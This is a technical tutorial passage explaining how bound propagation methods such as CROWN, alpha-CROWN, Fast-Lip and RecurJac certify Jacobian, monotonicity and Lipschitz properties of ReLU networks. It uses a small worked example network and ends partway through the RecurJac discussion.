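# Certifying Jacobian and gradient properties of ReLU networks with bound propagation

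## ReLU networks, their Jacobians and what a certificate says

The Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Each row corresponds to one output and each column to one input, so each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. If the network has only one output, the Jacobian has one row, which is the gradient.

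Backpropagation, the chain-rule algorithm used to train networks, efficiently computes the Jacobian at any chosen input, but the result describes only that input. Many uses require showing that a property holds for a whole set of inputs, for example that a predicted price never falls as floor area rises, or that a controller's output never changes faster than some limit. This set is called the input region and is usually a box around one input. A certificate is a proof that the property holds at every point in the region.

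Bound propagation produces such proofs by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds through a network, layer by layer. CROWN (2018) does this for the values that a network computes. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses bounds of that kind to derive bounds on every entry of the Jacobian. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats the chain-rule steps as further layers of the network and runs bound propagation through them too.

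### The network and its Jacobian

A feedforward ReLU network alternates two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number by zero: relu(z) = max(z, 0). With n linear layers, the computation runs:

- h₀ = x
- zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ, for k = 1, …, n
- hₖ = relu(zₖ), for k = 1, …, n − 1
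- f(x) = zₙ

Each entry of zₖ is a pre-activation, the input to one neuron's ReLU. Convolutional networks fit the same scheme because convolution is also linear.

To the left of zero the ReLU has slope 0, and to the right it has slope 1. Write Dₖ(x) for the diagonal matrix that holds the neuron slopes of layer k at input x. The chain rule then gives the Jacobian as a product:

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁(x) Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ W₂ D₁(x) W₁

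The weights are fixed, so the Jacobian depends on x only through the diagonal matrices, whose diagonal entries are 0 or 1 away from the kinks. Two inputs with the same activation pattern (the same neurons on and off) therefore have the same Jacobian. The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, on which the network is one affine function. When x crosses into a neighbouring polytope, at least one diagonal entry flips, and the Jacobian usually jumps.

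Training uses the derivative of the network with respect to its weights, with the data held fixed, whereas J(x) is the derivative with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. Berner, Elbrächter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* that a ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input but piecewise polynomial in its weights, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Bounds on the weight derivative matter for generalisation, which is how well performance on training data carries over to new data, while certificates of monotonicity, sensitivity and robustness concern the input derivative.

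### An example network

The following network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and is small enough to check by hand.

```
First layer:    a₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
                a₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂ + 3)

Second layer:   c₁ = relu(a₁ + a₂ − 3)
                c₂ = relu(a₁ − a₂ + 3)
                c₃ = relu(a₂)

Output:         f  = c₁ − c₂ + 0.75 c₃
```

In matrix form, W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W₂ has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1), and W₃ is the single row (1, −1, 0.75).

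Take x = (0.5, 0.5). The first layer gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3, the second gives c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 3, and the output is 2.25. All five pre-activations are positive, so all five slopes equal 1 and both diagonal matrices drop out of the product. Working from the output backwards, W₃W₂ = (0, 2.75). The output responds to a₂ at rate 2.75 and not at all to a₁, whose effects through c₁ and c₂ cancel. Multiplying by W₁ gives the Jacobian:

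J(0.5, 0.5) = (2.75, −2.75)

The same calculation for every activation pattern that occurs inside the box gives five cases.

| Part of the box | Neurons that are off | Jacobian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | none | (2.75, −2.75) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | c₂ | (2.75, −0.75) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | c₁ | (0.75, −2.75) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0, x₁ > x₂ | a₁, c₂ | (1.75, −1.75) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0, x₁ < x₂ | a₁, c₁ | (1.75, −1.75) |

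The last two rows have different activation patterns but equal Jacobians. Along the line between them, c₁ and c₂ swap which one is active, and f remains affine.

### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

At x = (0.5, 0) the pre-activation of c₂ is zero. The Jacobian is (2.75, −2.75) just above this point and (2.75, −0.75) just below it, so the ordinary derivative does not exist at the point.

Such points form a set of measure zero, because a ReLU network is Lipschitz continuous (its output changes at most in proportion to the change in its input) and, by Rademacher's theorem, every Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. Showing that the product formula gives the right derivative almost everywhere takes a further argument, because an inner layer can map a whole region of inputs onto a kink. Berner and colleagues give the simplest example, a ReLU that receives the constant 0, so that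 the chain rule uses the slope at zero for every network input. Their proof relies on the fact that where a pre-activation equals zero on a set of positive measure, its own derivative is zero almost everywhere on that set, so any slope assigned to the ReLU there is multiplied by zero.

A certificate has to cover the exceptional points too, so the literature uses a generalised derivative from *Generalized gradients and applications* (Clarke, 1975). The Clarke Jacobian at x is the convex hull of all limits of Jacobians along sequences of differentiable points that converge to x. For a single ReLU, it is {0} left of zero, {1} right of zero, and the interval [0, 1] at zero. For a ReLU network at a differentiable point, it contains only the ordinary Jacobian. In the example, the Clarke Jacobian at (0.5, 0) is the set of vectors (2.75, t) with t between −2.75 and −0.75. At the origin, where all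 the pieces meet, it is the triangle with corners (2.75, −2.75), (2.75, −0.75) and (0.75, −2.75).

### What the chain rule gives at a kink

Computing the Clarke Jacobian of a deep network from sequences is impractical, so people use the product formula again and allow any slope from 0 to 1 for a neuron at its kink. The result may be too large, because the chain rule, which is an equation for smooth functions, is only an inclusion for Clarke's derivative. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the true set lies inside the (convex hull of the) set that the chain rule produces and may be smaller.

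Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, illustrate the gap between the true derivative and the one software computes by writing the identity function as 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x). Its derivative is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns 2 at x = 0. Berner and colleagues note that every fixed choice of slope at zero gives a wrong derivative for some network.

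The example network has the same defect along the line x₁ = x₂ < 0, where a₁ is off and c₁ and c₂ are both at their kinks. With slopes s and t for those two neurons, the chain rule gives (0.75 + s + t) · (1, −1), which ranges from (0.75, −0.75) to (2.75, −2.75). The true Jacobian is (1.75, −1.75), but PyTorch, which sets s = t = 0, would return (0.75, −0.75).

*Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) contains an exact condition for the simplest case, a sum of ReLUs minus another sum of ReLUs, all at their kinks. The chain rule gives the true Clarke set if and only if the subspace spanned by the weight vectors of the added ReLUs and the subspace spanned by those of the subtracted ReLUs meet only at zero. On the line in question, f is relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁) plus a linear term. The two weight vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), span the same line, so the chain rule does not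 give the true Clarke set.

For certification, the error is in the safe direction. An upper bound that holds for every matrix in a set also holds for every matrix in a subset, and interval bounds on entries and upper bounds on norms remain valid on the convex hull. A method may therefore let each uncertain slope range over [0, 1] and bound the result. It must not rely on the single value that software returns at a kink. As Traoré (2026) recalls in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, that value depends on how the program represents the function and can lie outside the Clarke set.

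Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian when a network is in general position. A network is in general position if, for any group of neurons, the inputs at which their pre-activations are all zero form a finite union of polytopes whose dimension is the input dimension minus the number of neurons in the group. The choices of weights that violate this condition have measure zero. The example network, whose weights were picked by hand, violates it because c₁ and c₂ are both zero along a line segment, whereas general position would allow this only at isolated points.

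### The properties to certify

One kind of certificate proves that a Jacobian entry keeps the same sign throughout a region. If ∂f/∂x₁ is positive throughout the region, f is monotonically increasing in x₁ there. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ ranges from 0.75 to 2.75 over the box and ∂f/∂x₂ ranges from −2.75 to −0.75, so f increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂ throughout the box.

Another kind limits the size of the whole matrix. The local Lipschitz constant of f over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two of its points:

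L = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all x ≠ y in the region

Jordan and Dimakis prove that this number equals the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobian over the region, for functions with several outputs and for any choice of norms. They state the theorem for open regions, but the value is the same for a box. The matrix norm has to match the way we measure distance. Shi and colleagues measure an input change by its largest coordinate, the ℓ∞ norm, and for a single output the matching gradient norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the example, the largest such sum is 2.75 + 2.75 = 5.5. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) attain this value, since f rises from −0.5 at the first to 5 at the second while each coordinate changes by 1.

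A certificate can also show that the Jacobian is never zero, which rules out stationary points such as local minima inside the region. One entry whose range excludes zero is enough, so the bound ∂f/∂x₁ ≥ 0.75 in the example also rules out stationary points.

A method for proving such properties is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Only soundness is essential. Zhou and colleagues observe that underestimating a Lipschitz constant makes a sensitive network pass as safe, while overestimating it only raises false alarms, although a very loose bound raises so many that it becomes useless. They also require the code to be sound, because floating-point rounding can make a method with a correct proof return a wrong number. Their implementation rounds outward at every step to prevent this.

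Completeness is harder to achieve, and one obstacle appears on the line x₁ = x₂ < 0. The gradient is (1.75, −1.75) throughout a small box around (−0.5, −0.5), so the local Lipschitz constant is 3.5. A method that lets the slopes of c₁ and c₂ vary independently gives a sound bound of 5.5, but the bound stays at 5.5 however small the box becomes, because the line still passes through it. Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm is complete for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position, a class that excludes this network.

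### Why sampling gradients is not enough

The largest gradient norm found by sampling random points of the region is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, because the network attains every sampled gradient. Sampling cannot replace a proof of an upper bound, since the points may all miss the steepest piece. In the example, the gradient has size 5.5 on one quarter of the box and 3.5 on the rest. Ten uniformly random points all miss that quarter about 6% of the time, and the estimate is then 36% too low. Networks with hundreds of inputs can have many more pieces, some of them tiny.

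Jordan and Dimakis measured the shortfall on networks small enough for the true constant to be calculated exactly. On networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest sampled gradient was 42% below the true constant on average. On slightly larger networks trained on synthetic data, the shortfall was 33%. They also tested CLEVER, which samples gradients and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the largest one. Its estimates were 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic data, so a user cannot tell whether to correct them up or down.

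Sampling can still refute a claim of monotonicity, because a single gradient with a negative entry is enough. The gap between the largest sampled norm and a certified upper bound is the most by which that bound could be tightened.

To get an upper bound, a method must account for every Jacobian that the region can produce. The weights in the product formula are known, so all the uncertainty comes from the slopes, as Zhang and colleagues put it. A neuron is stable if its pre-activation stays on one side of zero throughout the region, and its slope is then known. In the example, x₁ − x₂ + 3 never drops below 1, so a₂ is always on. A neuron is unstable if its pre-activation may take either sign, and its slope is then an unknown value between 0 and 1. How much the Jacobian can vary therefore depends first on the guaranteed bounds on the pre-activations.

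## Bounding the neurons with CROWN

To decide whether a neuron is stable, a method needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its pre-activation that hold for every input in the region. The slope is 1 if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, the bounds do not determine the slope, and a sound method must treat the neuron as unstable. Loose bounds therefore make the method treat some neurons as unstable even though their true range lies on one side of zero.

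Exact limits would avoid this, but they take too much computation to find. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the exact minimum of a ReLU network over a region is in general NP-complete, and the pre-activation of a deep neuron is itself the output of a smaller ReLU network. Bound propagation instead computes limits that are valid but may be wider than the true range.

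### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest limits come from interval arithmetic, which carries one interval per neuron from the inputs forwards. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, give the rule for a linear layer z = Wh + b whose input h lies between h_low and h_high:

```
z_low  = W⁺ h_low  + W⁻ h_high + b
z_high = W⁺ h_high + W⁻ h_low  + b
```

Here W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ does the same for the negative entries. ReLU is nondecreasing, so its output lies between relu(z_low) and relu(z_high).

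In the example network, x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2] and x₁ − x₂ + 3 lies in [1, 5]. After the ReLU, a₁ lies in [0, 2] and a₂ in [1, 5]. The value entering c₁ is a₁ + a₂ − 3, so its interval runs from 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 to 2 + 5 − 3 = 4. The value entering c₂ is a₁ − a₂ + 3, so its interval runs from 0 − 5 + 3 = −2 to 2 − 1 + 3 = 4. The value entering c₃ is a₂, which lies in [1, 5].

The upper limit of 4 for c₁ is too high; the true maximum is 2. Reaching 4 would require a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 5 at the same input, but a₁ equals 2 only at (1, 1) and a₂ equals 5 only at (1, −1). An interval gives the range of each neuron's value but not how that value depends on the inputs, so the bounds for the next layer can combine extremes that never occur together.

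The ReLU does not cause this error. If a₁ were always on, the value entering c₁ would be 2x₁, with range [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic would still give [−4, 4]. Boetius and colleagues note that linear bound propagation, which includes CROWN, is exact on compositions of linear functions.

### Two lines around a ReLU

CROWN keeps the dependence on the inputs by bounding every neuron with linear functions. The linear layers need no approximation, which leaves the ReLUs. For an unstable neuron with limits l < 0 < u, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, enclose the ReLU between two lines:

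```
upper line:  relu(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)
lower line:  relu(z) ≥ α z,   for any α from 0 to 1
```

The upper line is the chord joining the points on the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. The ReLU is convex, so it lies below its chord. The lower line, αz, passes through the origin. It is at most z to the right of zero and at most 0 to the left, so it never rises above the ReLU. For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU, so the relaxation is exact.

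Any α in [0, 1] gives a valid bound, but some values give a tighter one. Fast-Lin, an earlier method, used the slope of the chord for the lower line as well. CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (αl² + (1 − α)u²)/2. The area is linear in α, so either α = 0 or α = 1 always minimises it.

On ReLU networks the two methods differ only in this lower line. Zhang and colleagues compared the radii within which each method could prove that no perturbation of an image changes the classifier's decision to a chosen wrong class. CROWN's radii were 19 to 21% larger on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26% larger on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, both with 1,024 neurons per layer. CROWN took about twice as long to compute.

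### Backward substitution

CROWN uses these lines to bound any pre-activation by a linear function of the inputs. It works backwards from the neuron in question, whose pre-activation is a linear combination of the previous layer's ReLU outputs. CROWN replaces each ReLU output with one of its two lines, which gives a linear combination of that layer's pre-activations. It then writes those as linear combinations of the outputs of the layer before, collects the coefficients and repeats until only the inputs remain.

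The sign of each coefficient determines which line CROWN uses. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for outputs with positive coefficients, because a larger output makes the total larger, and the lower line for outputs with negative coefficients. For a lower bound, the choices are reversed.

The last step finds the maximum or minimum of the linear function a·x + b over the input box. The inputs vary independently within the box, so the function is largest when xᵢ is at its upper limit wherever aᵢ is positive and at its lower limit wherever aᵢ is negative. If the box has centre x₀ and extends ε either side of it in every coordinate, the maximum is a·x₀ + b + ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The minimum is a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁.

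In the example, a₁ is unstable with l = −2 and u = 2. Its chord is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, and its lower line is α(x₁ + x₂). The other neuron, a₂, is always on, so it equals x₁ − x₂ + 3 exactly. For the value entering c₁, substitution gives:

```
a₁ + a₂ − 3  ≤  0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + (x₁ − x₂ + 3) − 3
             =  1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1
             ≤  1.5 + 0.5 + 1  =  3

a₁ + a₂ − 3  ≥  α(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 3) − 3
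             =  (1 + α)x₁ − (1 − α)x₂
             ≥  −(1 + α) − (1 − α)  =  −2
```

The lower limit is −2 whatever the value of α. The calculation for c₂ is the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged.

| Value entering | Intervals | CROWN | True range | Neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | unstable |
| a₂ | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | always on |
| c₁ | [−2, 4] | [−2, 3] | [−2, 2] | unstable |
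| c₂ | [−2, 4] | [−2, 3] | [−2, 2] | unstable |
| c₃ | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | [1, 5] | always on |

CROWN removes half of the excess, and the rest comes from the chord. At the input (1, −1), the pre-activation of a₁ is 0 and so is a₁, but the chord allows a₁ = 1, which raises the limit for c₁ from 2 to 3. No choice of α can help, because α sets the slope of the lower line, which the upper bound does not use. Splitting the neuron, which means treating the cases "a₁ on" and "a₁ off" separately, would remove the error.

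### Why the layers must go in order

The chord of a neuron depends on l and u, so CROWN must compute these limits before substituting through the neuron. The earlier bounds on c₁, for example, required the range of a₁. The first layer's limits come directly from the box and are exact. CROWN then bounds each pre-activation of the second layer as if it were the network's output, substituting back to the inputs. It does the same for the third layer, using the limits of the first two, and so on.

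Errors therefore accumulate. At z = 0 the chord lies above the ReLU by −ul/(u − l), and this gap loosens every later bound that uses the chord. For c₁ the gap would be 1 with the true limits, but it is 1.2 with CROWN's limits and 1.33 with those from intervals.

For m layers of n neurons each, the total computation grows as m²n³, because every layer needs its own substitution through all the layers before it. Zhang and colleagues (2018) still handled networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this layer-by-layer recursion as the simplest and tightest way to get the limits. A faster way is to compute the limits of all inner neurons with interval arithmetic and run backward substitution only once, from the output. However, the looser inner limits can leave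 more ReLU slopes unknown, which loosens the Jacobian bounds.

### Optimising the lower slopes

CROWN's rule for α looks at one neuron at a time and ignores what the rest of the network does with its output. The rule can do badly, as the output of the example shows. The output is f = c₁ − c₂ + 0.75c₃, and both c₁ and c₂ have limits [−2, 3]. For an upper bound on f, c₁ has a positive coefficient and needs its chord, 0.6z + 1.2. The coefficient of c₂ is negative, so c₂ needs its lower line αz, and the rule sets α = 1 because 3 is larger than 2. Substitution then gives:

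```
f  ≤  0.6(a₁ + a₂ − 3) + 1.2 − (a₁ − a₂ + 3) + 0.75a₂
   =  −0.4a₁ + 2.35a₂ − 3.6
```

Now a₁ has a negative coefficient, so we use its lower line, and the last step gives f ≤ 8.15. This is looser than the 7.75 from plain intervals, which CROWN is meant to improve on. Setting α = 0 for c₂ lowers CROWN's bound to 6.75. The true maximum is 5.75, at (1, −1).

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues treat the lower slopes as variables and optimise them, a method now known as alpha-CROWN. The final bound is a function of all the α values, so automatic differentiation can compute its gradient with respect to them. Each step moves the slopes in the direction that tightens the bound, then clips them to [0, 1]. In the example, the upper bound on f is 6.15 + 2α for α between 0.6 and 1, and 6.75 + α below 0.6, so the steps reduce α from CROWN's value of 1 to 0.

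The lower bound on f has its own set of slopes. It uses the lower line for c₁ and the chord for c₂, and optimisation again changes the lower line's slope from 1 to 0.

| Method | Bounds on f over the box |
| --- | --- |
| Intervals | [−3.25, 7.75] |
| CROWN | [−3.65, 8.15] |
| alpha-CROWN | [−2.25, 6.75] |
| True range | [−1.25, 5.75] |

Every α in [0, 1] gives a valid line, so every intermediate result is sound and the optimisation can stop at any time. A user can run it longer to get tighter bounds, whereas *Beta-CROWN* (2021) points out that plain CROWN does not improve with more time.

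A linear program can use the whole triangle between the chord, the line 0 and the line z to describe an unstable ReLU, whereas CROWN must pick a single lower line. Xu and colleagues recall that the slopes α correspond to the dual variables of this program, so with the same pre-activation limits the best slopes give exactly the program's bound. In the example, alpha-CROWN attains this bound of 6.75.

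In deeper networks, alpha-CROWN can give tighter bounds than the linear program. The program requires fixed limits for the inner neurons, but in alpha-CROWN those limits also come from backward substitution and depend on the slopes of earlier layers. Optimising all the slopes together tightens the inner limits, which lowers the chords and so tightens the output bounds. The linear program can't optimise the limits in this way, because treating them as variables would make it nonlinear. Xu and colleagues found that their bounds soon became tighter than those of a linear program built on unoptimised limits, and that on a GPU the computation could be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the program. Gradient steps may still miss the best slopes, and the error from the chord remains even with the best slopes.

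### From layered networks to computation graphs

The procedure so far assumes that each layer feeds only the next. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends it to any computation graph, meaning any acyclic graph of elementary operations. The paper's library, auto_LiRPA, needs only a linear relaxation for each type of operation. It performs the substitutions automatically for an ordinary PyTorch model, much as automatic differentiation computes gradients.

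The one new difficulty arises when several later operations use the same value. In the example, a₁ feeds both c₁ and c₂. In the upper bound on f with α = 1, it receives the coefficient 0.6 through c₁ and −1 through c₂. The library processes every operation that uses a value and adds the contributions (here 0.6 − 1 = −0.4) before it chooses a line. If it handled the two paths separately, it would use the chord of a₁ on one path and the lower line on the other, and lose the cancellation. Xu, Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds are sound for every such graph.

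They also compared linear and interval bounds on language models, where the input region contains every sentence formed by replacing some words with synonyms. A normally trained Transformer classified the sentiment of 82.0% of test sentences correctly. With interval bounds, they could prove that the classification stays correct under any single replacement for only 0.6% of the sentences, compared with 65.0% for linear bounds. On an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, neither kind of bound got above 0.6%. The gap also depends on training. With up to six replacements allowed, the proportion proved correct was 76.6% for Transformers trained to have tight interval bounds and 77.4% for those trained with a backward pass at the output. Interval arithmetic can thus be adequate for a network trained to have tight interval bounds, but a network trained without regard to verification usually needs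 tighter bounds.

The library is the core of alpha,beta-CROWN, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists first among 13 tools. The tool optimises the inner limits and the output bounds jointly, and splits neurons when that is not enough. It computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and Ladner and colleagues caution that such results may differ from those in the real arithmetic that many verification algorithms assume. A rounding error could make an unstable neuron look stable if one of its limits is very close to zero.

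Because alpha,beta-CROWN accepts general computation graphs, it can also bound the gradient graph, which is the network extended by its chain-rule steps. Li and colleagues describe how the same bound propagation applies, given a relaxation for the products of slopes and gradients.

### What the limits tell us about the Jacobian

Shi and colleagues use the pre-activation bounds to determine both the lines that enclose each ReLU in the original network and the values that each neuron's slope can take in the gradient graph.

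Sharper limits help with the slopes only if they change a neuron's classification or enter a later relaxation. Over the full box of the example, CROWN lowers the upper limit of c₁ from 4 to 3, but c₁ is unstable either way. On a smaller box, where both inputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, the sharper limits do change the classification. There x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.2, 1.8], so a₁ is always on, and a₂ lies in [2.2, 3.8]. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.6, 2.6] for the values entering c₁ and c₂, which leaves both neurons unstable. Backward substitution reduces these values to exactly 2x₁ and 2x₂, which both lie in [0.2, 1.8]. All five neurons are therefore on throughout this box, and the Jacobian is constant at (2.75, −2.75).

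Over the full box, a₂ and c₃ have slope 1 and three slopes remain unknown. Write d for the slope of a₁, s for that of c₁ and t for that of c₂. The product formula becomes:

```
∂f/∂x₁ =  0.75 + s + t + d(s − t)
∂f/∂x₂ = −0.75 − s − t + d(s − t)
```

Only five of the eight on/off combinations of these neurons occur inside the box, but the limits on individual pre-activations are not enough to identify which five. These limits only restrict each of d, s and t to between 0 and 1, and a bound on the Jacobian has to hold for every combination that the method cannot rule out.

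## Bounding the Jacobian with intervals: Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Once a method has limits on every pre-activation, it can fill in part of each slope matrix Dₖ. Over the full box of the example, the diagonal of D₁ is (d, 1) and the diagonal of D₂ is (s, t, 1), with d, s and t unknown. The product W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ then has uncertain entries, and the method must find limits for each entry that hold for all values of the unknown slopes.

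An entry of the Jacobian is a sum over all paths from one input to one output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and neuron slopes along it. No path passes through the same neuron twice, so the entry is linear in each slope when the others are fixed, and its extreme values occur where every slope is 0 or 1. In the example, trying all eight combinations of d, s and t in the formula for ∂f/∂x₁ gives [0.75, 2.75], which is also the true range over the box.

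The number of combinations doubles with every unstable neuron, so 100 unstable neurons give more than 10³⁰. Fast-Lip and RecurJac run in polynomial time because they avoid enumerating the combinations, but their bounds may be wider than the range that enumeration would give.

### The sign rule for the last hidden layer

Write Gₖ for the partial Jacobian of the output with respect to hₖ, the outputs of layer k. For a network with one output, Gₖ is a row with one entry per neuron. It starts as the output weights and grows by one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs:

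```
Gₙ₋₁ = Wₙ
Gₖ₋₁ = Gₖ Dₖ Wₖ
G₀   = J
```

The first step of this recurrence involves only one layer of unknown slopes. The entry of Gₙ₋₂ for neuron i is a sum over the neurons r of the last hidden layer:

Gₙ₋₂[i] = Σᵣ Wₙ[r] · dᵣ · Wₙ₋₁[r, i]

Here dᵣ is the slope of neuron r. Both weights are known numbers, and the slope is never negative, so each term has the same sign as the product of its weights. For the upper limit, we give every term with a positive product its largest possible slope and every term with a negative product its smallest. For the lower limit, we do the opposite. With ReLUs, an always-on neuron contributes its full product to both limits, and an always-off neuron contributes nothing. An unstable neuron contributes a positive product only to the upper limit and a negative product only to the lower limit.

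In the example, the products for a₁ are 1 through c₁, −1 through c₂ and 0 through c₃, so ∂f/∂a₁ = s − t lies in [−1, 1]. For a₂, the products are 1, 1 and 0.75, and c₃ is always on, so ∂f/∂a₂ = s + t + 0.75 lies in [0.75, 2.75].

If the slopes vary freely, the limits on each entry are exact, because each slope appears in only one of the entry's terms and the choices never conflict. However, different entries may need different slopes to reach their limits. ∂f/∂a₁ reaches 1 when s = 1 and t = 0, while ∂f/∂a₂ reaches 2.75 when s = t = 1. Adding the two maxima gives 3.75 as a limit on |∂f/∂a₁| + |∂f/∂a₂|, but no choice of s and t makes this sum larger than 2.75. Finding the true maximum of such a sum is much harder than bounding the entries, so both algorithms bound each entry separately. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that finding this maximum is equivalent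 to the NP-complete Max-Cut problem, even with one hidden layer.

### Fast-Lip: intervals from layer to layer

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lip together with Fast-Lin, the forerunner of CROWN. Fast-Lip first runs Fast-Lin to classify each neuron as always on, always off or unstable. It then applies the sign rule layer by layer, using the slope intervals from one layer to compute those for the next.

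After the first step, Gₖ[r] is no longer a known number but an interval [L, U]. Let w be the weight Wₖ[r, i] that multiplies it. The term Gₖ[r] · dᵣ · w then has these limits:

| Neuron r | Lower limit | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always on | min(wL, wU) | max(wL, wU) |
| unstable | min(wL, wU, 0) | max(wL, wU, 0) |
| always off | 0 | 0 |

Fast-Lip adds the limits of all the terms to get an interval for Gₖ₋₁[i], and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. In the example, the last step combines the intervals for a₁ and a₂. The neuron a₁ is unstable and has weight 1 from both inputs, so it contributes [−1, 1] to both derivatives. The neuron a₂ is always on and has weight 1 from x₁ and −1 from x₂:

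```
∂f/∂x₁  in  [−1, 1] + [0.75, 2.75]    =  [−0.25, 3.75]
∂f/∂x₂  in  [−1, 1] + [−2.75, −0.75]  =  [−3.75, 0.25]
```

Both intervals contain zero, so running Fast-Lip in this direction cannot certify that f increases with x₁ or that it decreases with x₂, although both are true.

The loss has the same cause as in interval arithmetic on the neurons' values. The entries for a₁ and a₂ depend on the same slopes s and t, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. ∂f/∂x₁ could reach −0.25 only if ∂f/∂a₁ were −1, which requires t = 1, and ∂f/∂a₂ were 0.75, which requires t = 0. Enumeration gave the true range even though it let d, s and t vary freely, so the entire excess comes from the intervals.

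This loss compounds with depth. When all of a layer's neurons are on, the width of each new interval is the sum of the old widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. These widths add even when terms of opposite sign cancel in the actual Jacobian.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip by the radius within which each could certify an image classifier's decision. Fast-Lin finds such a radius by bounding the outputs directly, whereas Fast-Lip divides the margin between the correct class and a chosen wrong one by a bound on how fast that margin can change. These are the average radii over 100 test images when the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any pixel value:

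| Network | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lip as a share of Fast-Lin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0251 | 81% |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0124 | 56% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0026 | 32% |
| Colour photographs, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 18% |
| Colour photographs, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | 6% |

Some of this shortfall would remain even with perfect Jacobian bounds, because dividing by the steepest slope assumes that the margin falls at that rate over the whole distance. On shallow networks, Fast-Lip can outperform Fast-Lin. Its average radius on the two-layer network was 5.10, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin, when perturbations were measured by the sum of their absolute changes. But Fast-Lip's results worsen sharply with depth, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it gives useful robustness bounds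 only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### Why merging helps

RecurJac (Zhang et al., AAAI 2019) keeps some of the dependence that Fast-Lip discards. Zhang and colleagues used it to look for regions without stationary points and to bound Lipschitz constants and robustness radii. Shi and colleagues later recast it as a special case of bound propagation with linear relaxations.

A network with two hidden layers shows the idea. The second hidden layer has one unstable neuron with slope d and one that is always on, and the output is the sum of the two. The first hidden layer has two neurons, p and q, which are both always on. The weights from p to the second layer are 1 and 1, and those from q are 1 and 0.5. This gives ∂f/∂p = d + 1 and ∂f/∂q = d + 0.5. An input x enters p with weight 1 and q with weight −1, so its derivative is the difference:

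∂f/∂x = (d + 1) − (d + 0.5)

Fast-Lip bounds the first bracket by [1, 2] and the second by [0.5, 1.5], so it bounds their difference by [−0.5, 1.5]. The true difference is always 0.5 because d cancels.

RecurJac finds the cancellation by multiplying the weight matrices before it bounds anything. Since p and q are always on, the two layers of weights on either side of them act as one:

```
weight from x to the unstable neuron:   1·1 + 1·(−1)    =  0
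weight from x to the always-on neuron:  1·1 + 0.5·(−1)  =  0.5

∂f/∂x  =  d·0 + 1·0.5  =  0.5
```

The unknown slope now has a weight of zero and no longer matters.

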